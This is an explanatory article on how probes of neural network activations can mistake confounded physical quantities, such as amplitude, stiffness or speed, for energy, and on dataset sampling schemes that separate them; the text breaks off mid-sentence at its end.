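# Confounded physical quantities in neural network probing, and datasets that separate them

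## Probes, and why a successful one can mislead

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds internally. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. To probe a layer, a researcher records its activations for many inputs and trains a much smaller model, the probe, to predict some known quantity from them. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, people usually conclude that the layer encodes the quantity.

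Probing dates from the mid-2010s. Language researchers used it to look for grammar in word representations, and Alain and Bengio proposed it for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). It has since spread to networks that predict physical systems, such as oscillators, pendulums, fluids and objects in video. For these networks, the target quantity, which the probe has to predict, might be energy, mass or viscosity. Researchers hope to find out whether a network that predicts motion well has also learned the quantities a physicist would use to describe it.

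Physical quantities are hard to probe for because they rarely vary independently. In most datasets, energy is correlated with amplitude, speed, mass or elapsed time. A probe for energy can therefore score well by using one of these instead, and the score alone does not show which quantity it used.

### A probe for the energy of a mass on a spring

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the motion of a mass swinging back and forth on a spring. They simulated 5,000 runs, or trajectories, of 65 time steps each, varying the starting position, starting velocity, frequency and time step size. Each network had to predict the next position and velocity from all the earlier ones.

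Their networks had between one and five layers, and each layer produced between 2 and 32 numbers at each time step. When a network with 32 numbers per layer is given the first twenty steps of a trajectory, its second layer produces 32 numbers for the twentieth step, which are called the activation. Energy is not in the input or the required output, so if the activation encodes energy, it does so even though the network was never explicitly trained to encode it.

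Kantamneni and colleagues probed for the coefficients that a numerical solver would need. A probe for the mass's energy would work the same way. It multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

predicted energy = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₂h₃₂ + b

Fitting the probe means choosing the 32 weights and the constant that minimize the squared differences between the predicted energy and the true energy, which the simulator supplies. The network stays frozen during fitting. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it.

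For a given mass and spring, position and velocity determine the energy, so a powerful enough probe could read both from the activations and compute the energy itself. Its success would then show only that energy can be computed from the layer, not that the layer encodes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same distinction and recommends simple probes for this reason. Energy depends on the squares of position and velocity, and a linear probe can't square anything because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations. If a linear probe finds energy, the squaring happened inside the network. Random weights can do some of that squaring too, so researchers also probe untrained networks.

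Even a linear probe can fit its training data whether or not the activations encode the property being probed. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and cars, in the activations of an image classifier. With 50 images containing the object and 50 without, every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%. Each image's activations contained far more numbers than there were training images, which makes a perfect fit nearly guaranteed. Researchers therefore fit a probe on a training set and score it on a separate test set. With the spring, each trajectory should go entirely into one set or the other, because without friction every step of a trajectory has the same energy.

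For a continuous target the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain on the test set:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose four test trajectories have energies of 2, 4, 6 and 8 joules, with a mean of 5. Guessing 5 every time gives squared errors that add up to 20, and an R² of 0. A probe that predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7 has squared errors that add up to 2, so its R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the mean. For example, a probe that gets the order backwards and predicts 8, 6, 4 and 2 has squared errors that add up to 80, and an R² of −3.

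The meaning of a high probe score is unsettled. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of probing in language research, found that researchers take good probe performance as evidence of a representation's "quality", its "readability" or the "extractability" of some property, often without defining the term. According to the survey, the score depends on the probe, the network and the datasets used to train each, but hardly anyone had studied how the size and make-up of the probe's dataset affect the result. That gap matters a great deal for physical quantities, because an R² of 0.95 for energy reflects both the activations and the chosen trajectories, and different trajectories could give a very different R² for the same network.

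### Where the correlations come from

A confound is another quantity that varies with the target in the data, so it can be used to predict the target. For the energy of a spring, the obvious confound is amplitude, the furthest distance the mass travels from its resting point. Suppose every trajectory uses the same spring and some layer encodes only amplitude. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, so a linear probe can't reproduce it exactly. But if amplitudes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best linear fit explains 94% of the variance in energy. A researcher who sees an R² of 0.94 would very likely report that the network encodes energy, even though it encodes only amplitude.

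The correlation between a spring's energy and its amplitude comes from the definition of energy. For a given spring, energy can be calculated from amplitude, so the two are correlated in any dataset that uses only that spring, however large. Fluids have the same problem. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) trained networks on simulated two-dimensional flow, with the velocity at each point as the input. The energy of such a flow is half the mean square of that velocity, so it is a simple statistic of the input. Even in a network with random weights, Modgil found a direction whose correlation with energy was 0.948. A dataset can weaken this kind of correlation by varying another quantity in the formula, such as the spring's stiffness. If the formula contains no other quantity, the target and the confound are the same thing, and it makes no sense to ask which of them the network encodes.

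Other correlations come from the dynamics. A spring with friction loses energy over time, so a probe that can read elapsed time can predict the energy from it, even though time is not part of the definition of energy. Amplitude and peak speed also decay, so all three quantities correlate with time and with each other. Modgil's flows had no driving force either, and many of their properties fell as the flows decayed. Modgil removed what elapsed time and the type of starting flow could predict before reporting the scores for flow structure, so that a network couldn't score well merely by encoding how late a frame was. Varying the friction between trajectories also helps, because the same elapsed time then corresponds to different energies.

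Sampling can also produce a correlation that has no physical basis. In a simulation of moving objects, the heavy ones might happen to be slow, perhaps because fast heavy objects kept knocking everything else out of the frame. A probe for mass can then read speed instead. In a small dataset, chance alone can cause this. If a researcher draws mass and speed independently for twenty trajectories, the correlation between them will still fall outside ±0.44 about one time in twenty. The researcher can easily fix this in a simulator by drawing the values again, but may be unable to fix it in recorded video, because the speeds of the filmed objects can't be changed.

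One dataset can easily have all three problems. Drawing new values at random, which most people would try, fixes only the sampling problem.

### A probe that found something absent

It is hard to tell when a physics probe is reading a confound, because nobody knows in advance what the activations contain. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) built a case in which they knew what the activations contained. The result is older and concerns text, but it remains the clearest demonstration of the problem.

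The experiment used 1,000 artificial sentences, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each had ten words, drawn either from a list of number words ("one", "fifteen", "thousand") or from a list of ordinary ones ("cloud", "river", "pencil"). Some sentences were then lengthened by adding the word "pad" ten times. Every sentence therefore had two yes-or-no properties, whether it contained number words and whether it was long. The model summed the pretrained 100-dimensional embeddings of a sentence's words and passed the result through a trainable layer of 50 units.

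They trained this layer, with a classifier on top, to detect number words. The training sentences were either all long or all short, so length didn't help with the task and training did not reward the layer for keeping it. Then they froze the layer and trained a probe on it to predict length.

They varied only how closely the two properties went together in the probe's data. They measured this as κ, the share of sentences in which the two labels agree, meaning that a sentence is either long with number words or short without them. A κ of 0.5 means the labels are unrelated, and a κ of 1 means each label determines the other. At κ = 0.5 the probe was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This control is important because it confirms that the probe could not read length from the layer. The probe's accuracy rose with κ. The representation had not changed and still lacked length,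 but a probe can do well by detecting number words and labeling those sentences long. At κ = 0.8, that rule alone is right 80% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern with real sentences and a pretrained language model, RoBERTa. The model classified whether one sentence contradicts another, and the probe tested for negation words such as "never" and "nobody", which are more common in contradictions. The probe appeared to detect negation in a representation that lacked it.

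A probe can also mislead when the layer does contain the concept. In one such run, the probe scored about 94.5% with no correlation in the data and higher as the correlation grew, so the confound inflated a partly genuine result. Kumar and colleagues also proved that a probe can use a correlated feature even when doing so cannot improve its accuracy. They assumed the most favourable conditions, in which the concept has its own separate coordinates in the activation and those coordinates alone allow perfect classification. They then considered a probe that maximises its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the correlated feature also sorts those examples correctly, giving it some weight increases the margin, so the best probe by this measure uses it. Ridge regression, which Modgil used to fit probes for the fluid, tends to mix correlated features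 for a related reason. It penalises large weights, and two small weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. A probe for energy may well therefore draw partly on amplitude, even in a network that encodes both.

The text experiment is artificial, but the image study by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggests that real probes often face a similarly convenient substitute. For each kind of object, the team first trained an ordinary probe, say for horses. They then trained a second probe whose positive examples were images without a horse that the first had wrongly marked as containing one. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse. Tested on real examples of the object, these second probes averaged 74%, against 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing, so most of what the ordinary probes achieved above chance was available from the surroundings alone. The two sets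 of weights also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions). The ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the quantity it decodes. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) decoded a pendulum's energy from a network at R² = 1.00, but overwriting the energy direction barely changed the network's next-state predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in language models, where many of the features a probe relied on did not drive the model's behaviour.

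Kumar and colleagues could set κ to 0.5 because number words and sentence length can vary independently. In a spring, a pendulum or a fluid, physical laws link some of the quantities, and a researcher has to work around those links. Can anyone build a dataset in which no other quantity predicts the target? If so, how much of the energy, mass or viscosity that earlier probes found can a probe still decode?

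## How energy depends on amplitude, speed, mass and stiffness

For energy, the answer depends on which quantities appear in its formula and which of them the dataset varies. A mass on a spring has kinetic energy because it moves, and potential energy because the spring stores some when it stretches. OpenStax's *Energy and the Simple Harmonic Oscillator*, a section of a college physics textbook, gives the total as

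E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Here m is the mass in kilograms, v is its speed in metres per second, x is its distance from the resting point in metres, and k is the spring's stiffness, the force in newtons needed to stretch it by one metre. The energy E is in joules.

Without friction, E stays constant during a run. At the furthest point the mass stops for an instant, so all the energy is potential and x equals the amplitude A. At the resting point the spring exerts no force and the speed reaches its peak, vmax, so all the energy is kinetic. This gives two more ways to write the same number:

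E = ½kA² = ½m·vmax²

OpenStax uses the example of a 900 kg car whose suspension has a stiffness of 65,300 newtons per metre. After a bump, the car bounces with an amplitude of 10 cm. The suspension's stiffness and this amplitude give an energy of 327 joules. The car's peak speed is 0.852 metres per second, so ½mv² also gives 327 joules. The same expression applies to a body moving without a spring, such as a puck sliding on ice.

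For a pendulum, a weight on a light rod, the energy is

E = mgL(1 − cos θmax)

where m is the mass of the weight, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s² on Earth), L is the length of the rod, and θmax is the largest angle the rod makes with the vertical. L(1 − cos θmax) is the height the weight gains on each swing. The formula holds as long as the pendulum swings back instead of going over the top.

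### With fixed parameters, energy is amplitude

In *PHAST*, Bhardwaj and Bajaj (2026) trained networks to forecast the behavior of pendulums and other systems. Their simulated single pendulum always has a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, so without friction, its amplitude and energy determine each other. A swing to 60° has an energy of 4.9 joules, and a swing to 90° has 9.81 joules.

Many public datasets use the same mass and stiffness in every run. *Which priors matter?* (Botev, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) released 17 datasets for testing networks that learn dynamics from images. In the basic spring dataset, every run has a stiffness of 2 and a mass of 0.5, so energy equals A². A network that encodes either quantity therefore encodes both, and we can't use probe scores to distinguish them.

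A layer that encodes only plain amplitude should score a bit below 1 for energy (0.94 in the earlier example). Scores of 1.00 for energy and 0.94 for amplitude therefore show that the layer holds the square of the amplitude, not the amplitude itself. But with one spring, energy, squared amplitude and squared peak speed differ only by constant factors, which the probe's weights absorb, so the scores are no evidence for energy over the other two. The gap between the scores also nearly vanishes when the amplitudes are similar. If they range evenly from 0.9 to 1.1 metres, a linear fit on plain amplitude explains 99.9% of the variance in energy.

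### When stiffness or mass varies too

Varying the stiffness loosens the tie, though less than one might expect. Taking logarithms of E = ½kA² turns the product into a sum:

log E = log k + 2 log A + log ½

Suppose a researcher draws k and A independently for each run. Write σk² for the variance of log k and σA² for the variance of log A. The variances of independent terms add up, and doubling a term multiplies its variance by four, so the variance of log E is σk² + 4σA². A probe for log E that can read only amplitude accounts for the second part and misses the first. Its score is therefore

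R² = 4σA² / (σk² + 4σA²)

If stiffness and amplitude have equal spreads on the logarithmic scale, for example if both vary by a factor of three, amplitude alone scores 4/5, or 0.80, and stiffness alone scores the remaining 0.20. Collecting more data doesn't change these numbers, because the 4 is the square of amplitude's exponent in the energy formula.

| Range of amplitude | Range of stiffness | R² from amplitude alone | R² from stiffness alone |
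|---|---|---|---|
| factor of 3 | fixed | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| factor of 3 | factor of 1.7 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| factor of 3 | factor of 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| factor of 3 | factor of 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| factor of 3 | factor of 81 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

So an R² of 0.80 for energy, which would look respectable in most papers, may be no evidence that the network encodes energy. Widening the range of stiffness doesn't remove the problem, because it weakens amplitude as a confound but makes stiffness a strong one, as the last row shows.

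Conversely, a layer that encodes only log energy would score 0.80 on a probe for log amplitude and 0.20 on a probe for log stiffness. A researcher who probed for all three could easily and wrongly conclude that the layer also represents amplitude fairly well and stiffness a little.

Beating 0.80 isn't enough either, because a layer might encode stiffness and amplitude separately without combining them. If it stores their logarithms, a linear probe for log energy can add them and score 1.00. Probing for energy itself is only slightly stricter, because a linear probe can't multiply. If k and A each range evenly and independently from 1 to 3, a linear probe that reads the two separately explains 93% of the variance in energy. Only the remaining 7% requires the squaring and multiplying that would show the network had computed energy.

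For a freely moving body, log E = log m + 2 log v + log ½, which has the same form. With independent draws and equal spreads, speed alone earns 0.80 and mass alone earns 0.20. If mass and speed have a correlation of ρ on the logarithmic scale, still with equal spreads, the shares become

speed alone: (2 + ρ)² / (5 + 4ρ)

mass alone: (1 + 2ρ)² / (5 + 4ρ)

When heavy objects tend to be fast (ρ = 0.5), the score is 0.89 for speed and 0.57 for mass. When heavy objects tend to be slow (ρ = −0.5), the score is 0.75 for speed and exactly 0 for mass. In the second dataset, heavier objects' lower speed cancels the effect of their extra mass on average, so mass and energy are uncorrelated even though mass is one of the two variables in the energy formula.

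Varying the mass on a spring does not separate energy from amplitude, because the energy, ½kA², does not depend on mass. Botev and colleagues made a harder version of their spring dataset with varying masses. *SyMetric* (Higgins, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) lists masses from 0.2 to 1.0, with the stiffness still at 2, so energy is still A² in every run. The varying mass does weaken the relationship between energy and peak speed, since vmax = A√(k/m). With the amplitudes and masses in this dataset, peak speed explains about 80% of the variance in log energy, and amplitude explains all of it.

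A pendulum's energy depends on its mass, length, gravity and maximum angle, so a probe for energy could be picking up any of these four quantities instead. In the harder pendulum dataset from Higgins and colleagues, mass ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, length from 0.5 to 1.0 and gravity from 3 to 4. If the maximum angle also varied, independently and uniformly, between 74° and 132°, mass would account for 48% of the variance in log energy, the angle for 28%, length for 20% and gravity for about 3%. Mass would therefore be the best single proxy for energy, ahead of amplitude, which is the confound usually suspected.

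The choice of zero also matters for the pendulum. Potential energy is only defined up to an added constant, and Bhardwaj and Bajaj write it as both −mgL cos θ and mgL(1 − cos θ). Their pendulum has one mass and one length, so the two expressions differ by a constant, which the probe's constant term absorbs. If mass varies, the difference varies too, and the expressions become different probe targets. For swings to exactly 90°, the first gives every pendulum an energy of zero, while the second gives an energy proportional to mass. Two researchers using different expressions could therefore probe the same activations for "energy" and disagree about how badly mass confounds it.

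### Kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian

Some papers probe for kinetic energy (T) and potential energy (V) as well as total energy. Physicists also use the Lagrangian, T − V, from which Landau and Lifshitz derive the equations of motion in *Mechanics* (1976). A paper that decodes T, V and the Lagrangian seems to have found three quantities.

Within one trajectory without friction, it has found one. T and V add up to E, which doesn't change, so whenever one rises the other falls by the same amount and their correlation is exactly −1. The Lagrangian follows too:

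T − V = T − (E − T) = 2T − E

The bouncing car's total energy stays at 327 joules, so when its kinetic energy T is 100 joules, its potential energy V must be 227 and its Lagrangian, T − V, must be −127. By adjusting the constant, a researcher can turn a linear probe for T into a probe for V if they also flip the sign of every weight, or into a probe for the Lagrangian if they double the weights. All three probes have the same R². Total energy can't be probed in a single trajectory because it doesn't vary.

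Across many trajectories, T and V are less strongly correlated because E differs between runs. For springs at random points in their cycle, with energies spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation is only −0.33. But E is still the sum of T and V, and the Lagrangian is their difference. If linear probes for T and V are fitted by least squares, adding their weights gives exactly the least-squares probe for E, and subtracting the V weights from the T weights gives the one for the Lagrangian. High probe scores for all four quantities therefore represent at most two separate findings.

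A related ambiguity arises when networks learn whole theories. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built networks that learn one function of position and velocity for each physical system, plus a shared final layer that turns the function's derivatives into an acceleration. They checked whether the learned function looked more like T + V or T − V. When they trained on only an oscillator or a pendulum, over 90% of the networks learned something like T + V. After they added harder systems, the networks shifted towards T − V.

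They also measured how closely the terms in the final layer matched each description. For a relativistic oscillator, the Lagrangian description had an R² of 0.9999 and the energy description 0.9995, too close to favor either. For a double pendulum, the scores were 0.97 and 0.73. Their samples covered many combinations of position and velocity, so T and V did not have the fixed relationship they have in a single run. The simple systems were ambiguous because both descriptions lead to the same, or nearly the same, equation of motion.

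### What the motion leaves undetermined

So far the energy labels have come from a simulator, which knows the mass and the stiffness. The network often sees only positions, and positions do not determine energy. Newton's law for the spring is

m × acceleration = −kx, so acceleration = −(k/m)x

Mass and stiffness affect the motion only through their ratio, k/m. A 0.9 kg model of the 900 kg car, with a suspension a thousand times softer, bounces at the same rate after the same 10 cm bump, and its recorded positions are identical. Its energy is 0.327 joules instead of 327. Recording velocities as well, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for their transformers, doesn't distinguish the cars, because their velocities are also the same.

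The same holds for systems other than springs. Landau and Lifshitz note that multiplying a system's Lagrangian by any constant leaves its equations of motion unchanged. For the masses, this amounts to choosing a different unit, so only the ratios between masses are physically meaningful. In *FoLaSim*, a simulator for testing whether world models understand robot dynamics, Gu and Yan (2026) extend the argument to systems with friction, where every free motion stays the same if mass, potential energy and dissipation all grow by the same factor.

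What positions do fix is the energy per unit mass. For one free oscillator,

E/m = ½(k/m)A² = ½vmax²

Both sides can be calculated from the recorded motion, and for both cars the result is 0.363 joules per kilogram. This equals half the squared peak speed, whatever masses and stiffnesses the researcher samples. Energy per unit mass can be calculated from the positions, but absolute energy cannot. No dataset of free oscillators can separate energy per unit mass from peak speed, so claiming that a network encodes one is the same as claiming that it encodes the other. Computing energy per unit mass is still notable, because the network has to combine a changing position and a changing velocity into a number that stays constant.

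A pendulum's mass cancels out of its equation of motion, so heavy and light weights swing alike. If the network sees only angles, even the energy per unit mass is undetermined, because the angles depend on gravity and length only through the ratio g/L. A one-metre pendulum on Earth and a two-metre pendulum under twice the gravity trace the same angles over time, but the second has four times the energy per kilogram. Knowing g resolves this, because the length can then be calculated from the period.

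The motion of several interacting bodies gives more information about their masses. When two pucks collide, the lighter one changes speed more, and the ratio of the changes gives the ratio of the masses. This determines the masses only up to a common factor. Bhardwaj and Bajaj note that the same is true of bodies attracting each other by gravity, unless the gravitational constant is known.

Applying a known force reveals the missing factor. If each car gets a one-newton push, the model car accelerates a thousand times as much. Gu and Yan use this effect to build pairs of robots that look identical and move identically when left alone, but respond differently to the same motor torque. A controller can hide the difference by forcing the robot along a set path. When they put a payload on a real arm, the motors' effort changed but the motion did not.

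The Lagrangian and the momentum are even less determined than energy. *Variational Learning of Euler-Lagrange Dynamics from Data* (2021) shows that rescaling a Lagrangian, or adding the time derivative of any function of position to it, leaves the motion unchanged. These changes do alter the momentum derived from the Lagrangian, so the momentum's values need not have a physical meaning. A researcher who probes for either quantity has picked one of infinitely many versions that fit the data equally well.

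Networks trained on motion run into this problem. To compare a learned energy function with the true one, Higgins and colleagues had to allow for an unknown constant factor, which can be negative. Bhardwaj and Bajaj gave some networks the correct potential energy and mass of a pendulum with air drag, and these networks recovered the drag with an R² of 1.00. Networks with less built-in physics predicted the motion slightly better (an error of 0.056 against 0.064) but recovered the drag with an R² of only 0.18. Knowing the potential energy should in principle be enough to determine the rest, so their poor recovery of the drag is a practical failure. Either way, accurate predictions are poor evidence that a network has found the right parameters.

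### Where a probe could get absolute energy from

If a probe decodes absolute energy, in joules, from a network that saw only positions, the energy scale must have come from the dataset, because it cannot be determined from the motion alone.

The simplest way for energy to be confounded with another quantity is for a parameter to stay constant. In the basic spring dataset from Botev and colleagues, the mass is always 0.5, so energy is always half the energy per unit mass. The probe can learn that factor from its training labels, even if the network has no information about mass. The harder version varies the mass but keeps the stiffness constant, so the probe can learn the stiffness factor from the labels and get the energy exactly from amplitude. A probe can therefore score perfectly on either dataset even if the network has no information about mass or stiffness beyond their ratio.

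When nothing is held constant, the sampling limits how well log energy can be predicted from positions. If mass is independent of peak speed and the two have equal spreads, the best possible R² is 0.80, by the same calculation as before. If the researcher instead draws mass, stiffness and amplitude independently with equal spreads, the best possible R² is 0.90. Amplitude still accounts for 0.80, and the frequency of the oscillation adds 0.10 because a fast oscillation is more likely to come from a stiff spring. The sampling creates this correlation between stiffness and frequency, and different ranges would make it stronger or weaker. The mechanics doesn't require it, since a fast oscillation could equally come from a light mass.

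A score above the ceiling means that the dataset leaks the scale in some other way. Mass might be correlated with amplitude or starting position, or it might be visible in image data. Botev and colleagues draw each ball with an area proportional to its mass, so a network trained on their pendulum images could estimate the mass from the size of the ball, the energy per unit mass from the swing, and the absolute energy from the two together. The probe would then predict the energy correctly, but partly because the ball's drawn size reveals its mass. If every ball were the same size, the best possible score would fall back to what the motion and the sampling allow.

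## Sampling trajectories so that the quantities separate

How closely energy correlates with amplitude, stiffness or mass depends on how the researcher chooses the parameters of each run. In a simulator, the researcher can choose them so that a particular confound doesn't predict the target. The energy formula limits this, because removing one correlation usually strengthens another.

### Independent draws and factorial grids

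The simplest method is to sample each parameter independently, so that a run's stiffness does not predict its amplitude. With few runs, the two can still be correlated by chance. A factorial grid prevents this. For example, simulating every combination of five stiffnesses and five amplitudes gives 25 runs. Each stiffness occurs equally often with each amplitude, so their correlation is exactly zero.

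Neuroscientists call this counterbalancing. They train classifiers to tell from a brain recording what a person was looking at, which is much like probing a network. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016) describes an example experiment in which twenty volunteers saw pictures of animate and inanimate things and pressed a different button for each category. If the left button had always meant "animate", the classifier could have detected the finger movement instead of the picture, so the team swapped the buttons between seven-minute blocks.

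Drawing stiffness and amplitude independently works well when probing for either one, but poorly when probing for energy, which depends on both. If the two have equal spreads on a logarithmic scale, predicting energy from amplitude alone still scores 0.80.

### Choosing energy and amplitude first

To separate energy from amplitude, the researcher can draw those two at random and calculate the stiffness that makes them fit together. For each run:

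1. Draw log E from a normal distribution with a standard deviation, or spread, of 2s.
2. Draw log A independently, with a spread of s.
3. Set k = 2E/A².
4. Start the mass at a random point in its cycle and simulate.

The spread of 2s is what log energy would have with a single spring, where log E is 2 log A plus a constant.

Energy and amplitude are now independent, so a probe that can read only amplitude scores 0 for energy. Stiffness has taken over as the confound. Since log k = log E − 2 log A + log 2, its variance is 4s² + 4s² = 8s² and its spread is 2.83s. The two correlations are

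log k with log A: −2s² / (s × 2.83s) = −0.71

log k with log E: 4s² / (2s × 2.83s) = +0.71

A probe that reads only stiffness scores 0.71², or 0.50, for log energy, so a probe for energy has to beat 0.50 instead of 0.80.

This requires a wide range of springs. With s = 0.3 in natural logarithms, two spreads either way give a 3.3-fold range of amplitude, an 11-fold range of energy and about a 30-fold range of stiffness. Much of the stiffness range only offsets the variation in amplitude, because a swing 3.3 times as wide needs a spring one-eleventh as stiff to hold the same energy. If the mass is fixed, the stiffest spring also oscillates about 5.5 times as fast as the softest. If the softest spring completes one cycle in 65 time steps, the trajectory length used by Kantamneni and colleagues, the stiffest has only about 12 steps per cycle.

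The training data of a network trained on a narrower range may not include such soft or stiff springs. A low probe score could then result from the unfamiliar input, even if the network encodes energy for springs within its training range. The researcher can train a new network on the wide range from the start. For an existing network, it is probably safer to stay inside its training range and accept a narrower spread of amplitudes.

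The wide range has one further benefit. When stiffness and amplitude each ranged evenly from 1 to 3, a linear probe that read them separately could explain 93% of the variance in energy. With the draws above and s = 0.3, it explains 57%, so squaring and multiplying account for much more of the score. (A layer that stored the two logarithms would reach 83%.)

The choice of which parameter to solve for matters. In a pendulum, drawing energy and maximum angle and then solving for mass would be a mistake, because mass does not affect the angles. Solving for length works if gravity and mass are the same in every run. A pendulum that swings to 30° then has the same energy as one that swings to 90° if it is about 7.5 times as long.

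### Why one correlation always remains

No sampling scheme can make energy uncorrelated with both stiffness and amplitude. Log energy is log k plus 2 log A plus a constant, so

variance of log E = covariance(log E, log k) + 2 × covariance(log E, log A)

If both covariances are zero, the variance is zero too. Every run then has the same energy and there is nothing to probe for.

Both correlations can be small, though. Suppose log k has a spread of 2s, log A has a spread of s, and the correlation between them is −0.8. Each then explains only 10% of the variance in log energy, but together they explain all of it. Because their effects mostly cancel, energy varies only 4.6-fold when s is 0.3.

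Psychologists who study how people judge the number of dots in a picture have the same problem. Total dot area equals the number of dots times the area of each dot, so holding either area constant across pictures makes the other vary with the number of dots. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* gives a correlation of −0.89 between log number and the area of each dot in pictures with a constant total area.

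They now usually address this by varying three independent quantities on logarithmic scales: number, size and spacing. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* defines a change in size as a change in the area of each dot while the number stays fixed, so the total area changes too. Similarly, a change in spacing changes the area of the field that contains the dots while the number stays fixed. If size is the product of the two dot areas and has the same spread as number, the area of each dot correlates with number at −0.71, and the total area correlates with number at +0.71. These values match those for the spring because the algebra is the same.

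In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) used pictures of dots whose number, size and spacing varied independently to find out what a linear classifier picks up from a neural network. They trained 144 networks on the pictures without number labels, then trained a linear classifier on the networks' activations to choose which of two pictures had more dots. Because the three quantities varied independently, the team could estimate how strongly each one influenced the choices. They expressed the result as an angle to each quantity, where 0° means that the choices depended on that quantity alone.

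After one pass through the training pictures, the networks' choices were closer to the total perimeter of the dots (12° away) than to their number (16°). After 200 passes, the choices were closest to number (4.5°) and 16° from total perimeter, though size and spacing still biased them a little. With ordinary pictures, in which more dots usually means more perimeter, the networks would probably have seemed to encode number after just one pass.

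### Matched sets

In a matched set, one quantity stays the same while others vary. Suppose the mass is 1 kg and we have four probes for energy, of which one actually reads energy and the others read amplitude, stiffness and peak speed. All four output the correct energy for a spring with a stiffness of 4 and an amplitude of 1. The amplitude probe then outputs 2A², the stiffness probe k/2, and the speed probe ½vmax².

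| Stiffness, amplitude | Probe reads energy (correct) | Reads amplitude | Reads stiffness | Reads peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal energy: 1, 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Equal energy: 4, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal energy: 16, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Equal amplitude: 1, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal amplitude: 4, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal amplitude: 16, 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

In the equal-amplitude runs, the amplitude probe outputs 2 every time, which distinguishes it from an energy probe. These runs don't distinguish the stiffness probe from an energy probe, but the equal-energy runs distinguish both. Neither set distinguishes the peak-speed probe, because energy is half the square of peak speed when the mass is 1 kg.

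Real probes often mix correlated features. A probe for log energy that gives half its weight to energy and half to amplitude outputs 4, 2 and 1 on the equal-energy runs, and 1, 2 and 4 on the equal-amplitude runs. With many equal-energy groups, researchers can measure the mix by plotting predicted log energy against log amplitude within each group. The slope is 0 if the probe uses only energy, 2 if it uses only amplitude, and 1 if it weights them equally. Researchers can run the same test on fluids by rescaling the starting velocities so that different flows have the same energy.

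A probe trained on ordinary data can fail this test even if the layer encodes energy, because its training data didn't penalise it for using amplitude instead. The researcher should then train a new probe on runs where energy and amplitude vary independently. There is little reason to doubt that the layer encodes energy unless the new probe fails too.

### Reversing the correlation

A stricter test uses runs in which larger amplitudes go with lower energies. For example, runs with amplitudes of 0.5, 1 and 2 and stiffnesses of 64, 4 and 0.25 have energies of 8, 2 and 0.5. The amplitude probe outputs 0.5, 2 and 8, which is the reverse order of the true energies.

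Suppose a researcher trains a probe for log energy on runs that all have the same stiffness, and then tests it on other sets with the same average and spread of log energy. Its R² depends on what it reads:

| Probe reads | Same stiffness | Energy and amplitude independent | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half energy, half amplitude | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
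| Amplitude | 1.00 | −1.00 | −3.00 |

The reversed set separates the probes most clearly, but it needs a 256-fold range of stiffness to cover a four-fold range of amplitude. It also rules out only amplitude, because stiffness rises with energy and a probe that reads stiffness could pass.

Researchers who study number perception have used similar tests. In *Visual stimulus parameters seriously compromise the measurement of approximate number system acuity*, Szűcs, Nobes and colleagues (2013) gave children and adults number comparisons in which visual cues rose with number in some trials but not in others. The classifier in Testolin and colleagues' networks did better when size and spacing varied in the same direction as number than when they varied in the opposite direction, especially early in training.

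Gu and Yan apply the idea to appearance. Besides the lookalike robots with different dynamics, their simulator can produce robots that look different but have the same dynamics. Before a model forecasts one robot's motion, the researcher can give it example motion from either a lookalike with different dynamics or a different-looking robot with the same dynamics. If appearance misleads the model, its forecasts will follow the lookalike's dynamics.

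### Separating energy from peak speed

Energy is ½m·vmax², so only runs with different masses can separate it from peak speed. With a stiffness of 4 N/m and an amplitude of 1 m, masses of 1, 4 and 16 kg all have an energy of 2 joules, but their peak speeds are 2, 1 and 0.5 metres per second. The peak-speed probe from the table outputs 2, 0.5 and 0.125 joules, so it is wrong for the two heavier masses. The amplitude probe is still correct for all three.

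To deal with both at once, the researcher can draw energy, amplitude and peak speed independently, then set k = 2E/A² and m = 2E/vmax². The oscillation's frequency is vmax/A radians per second, so it is also independent of energy. The positions of a free oscillator depend only on amplitude, frequency and starting point. If the network receives only these positions, no probe can score above 0 for energy.

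A higher score then requires input that reveals the mass, and there are at least three ways to provide it:

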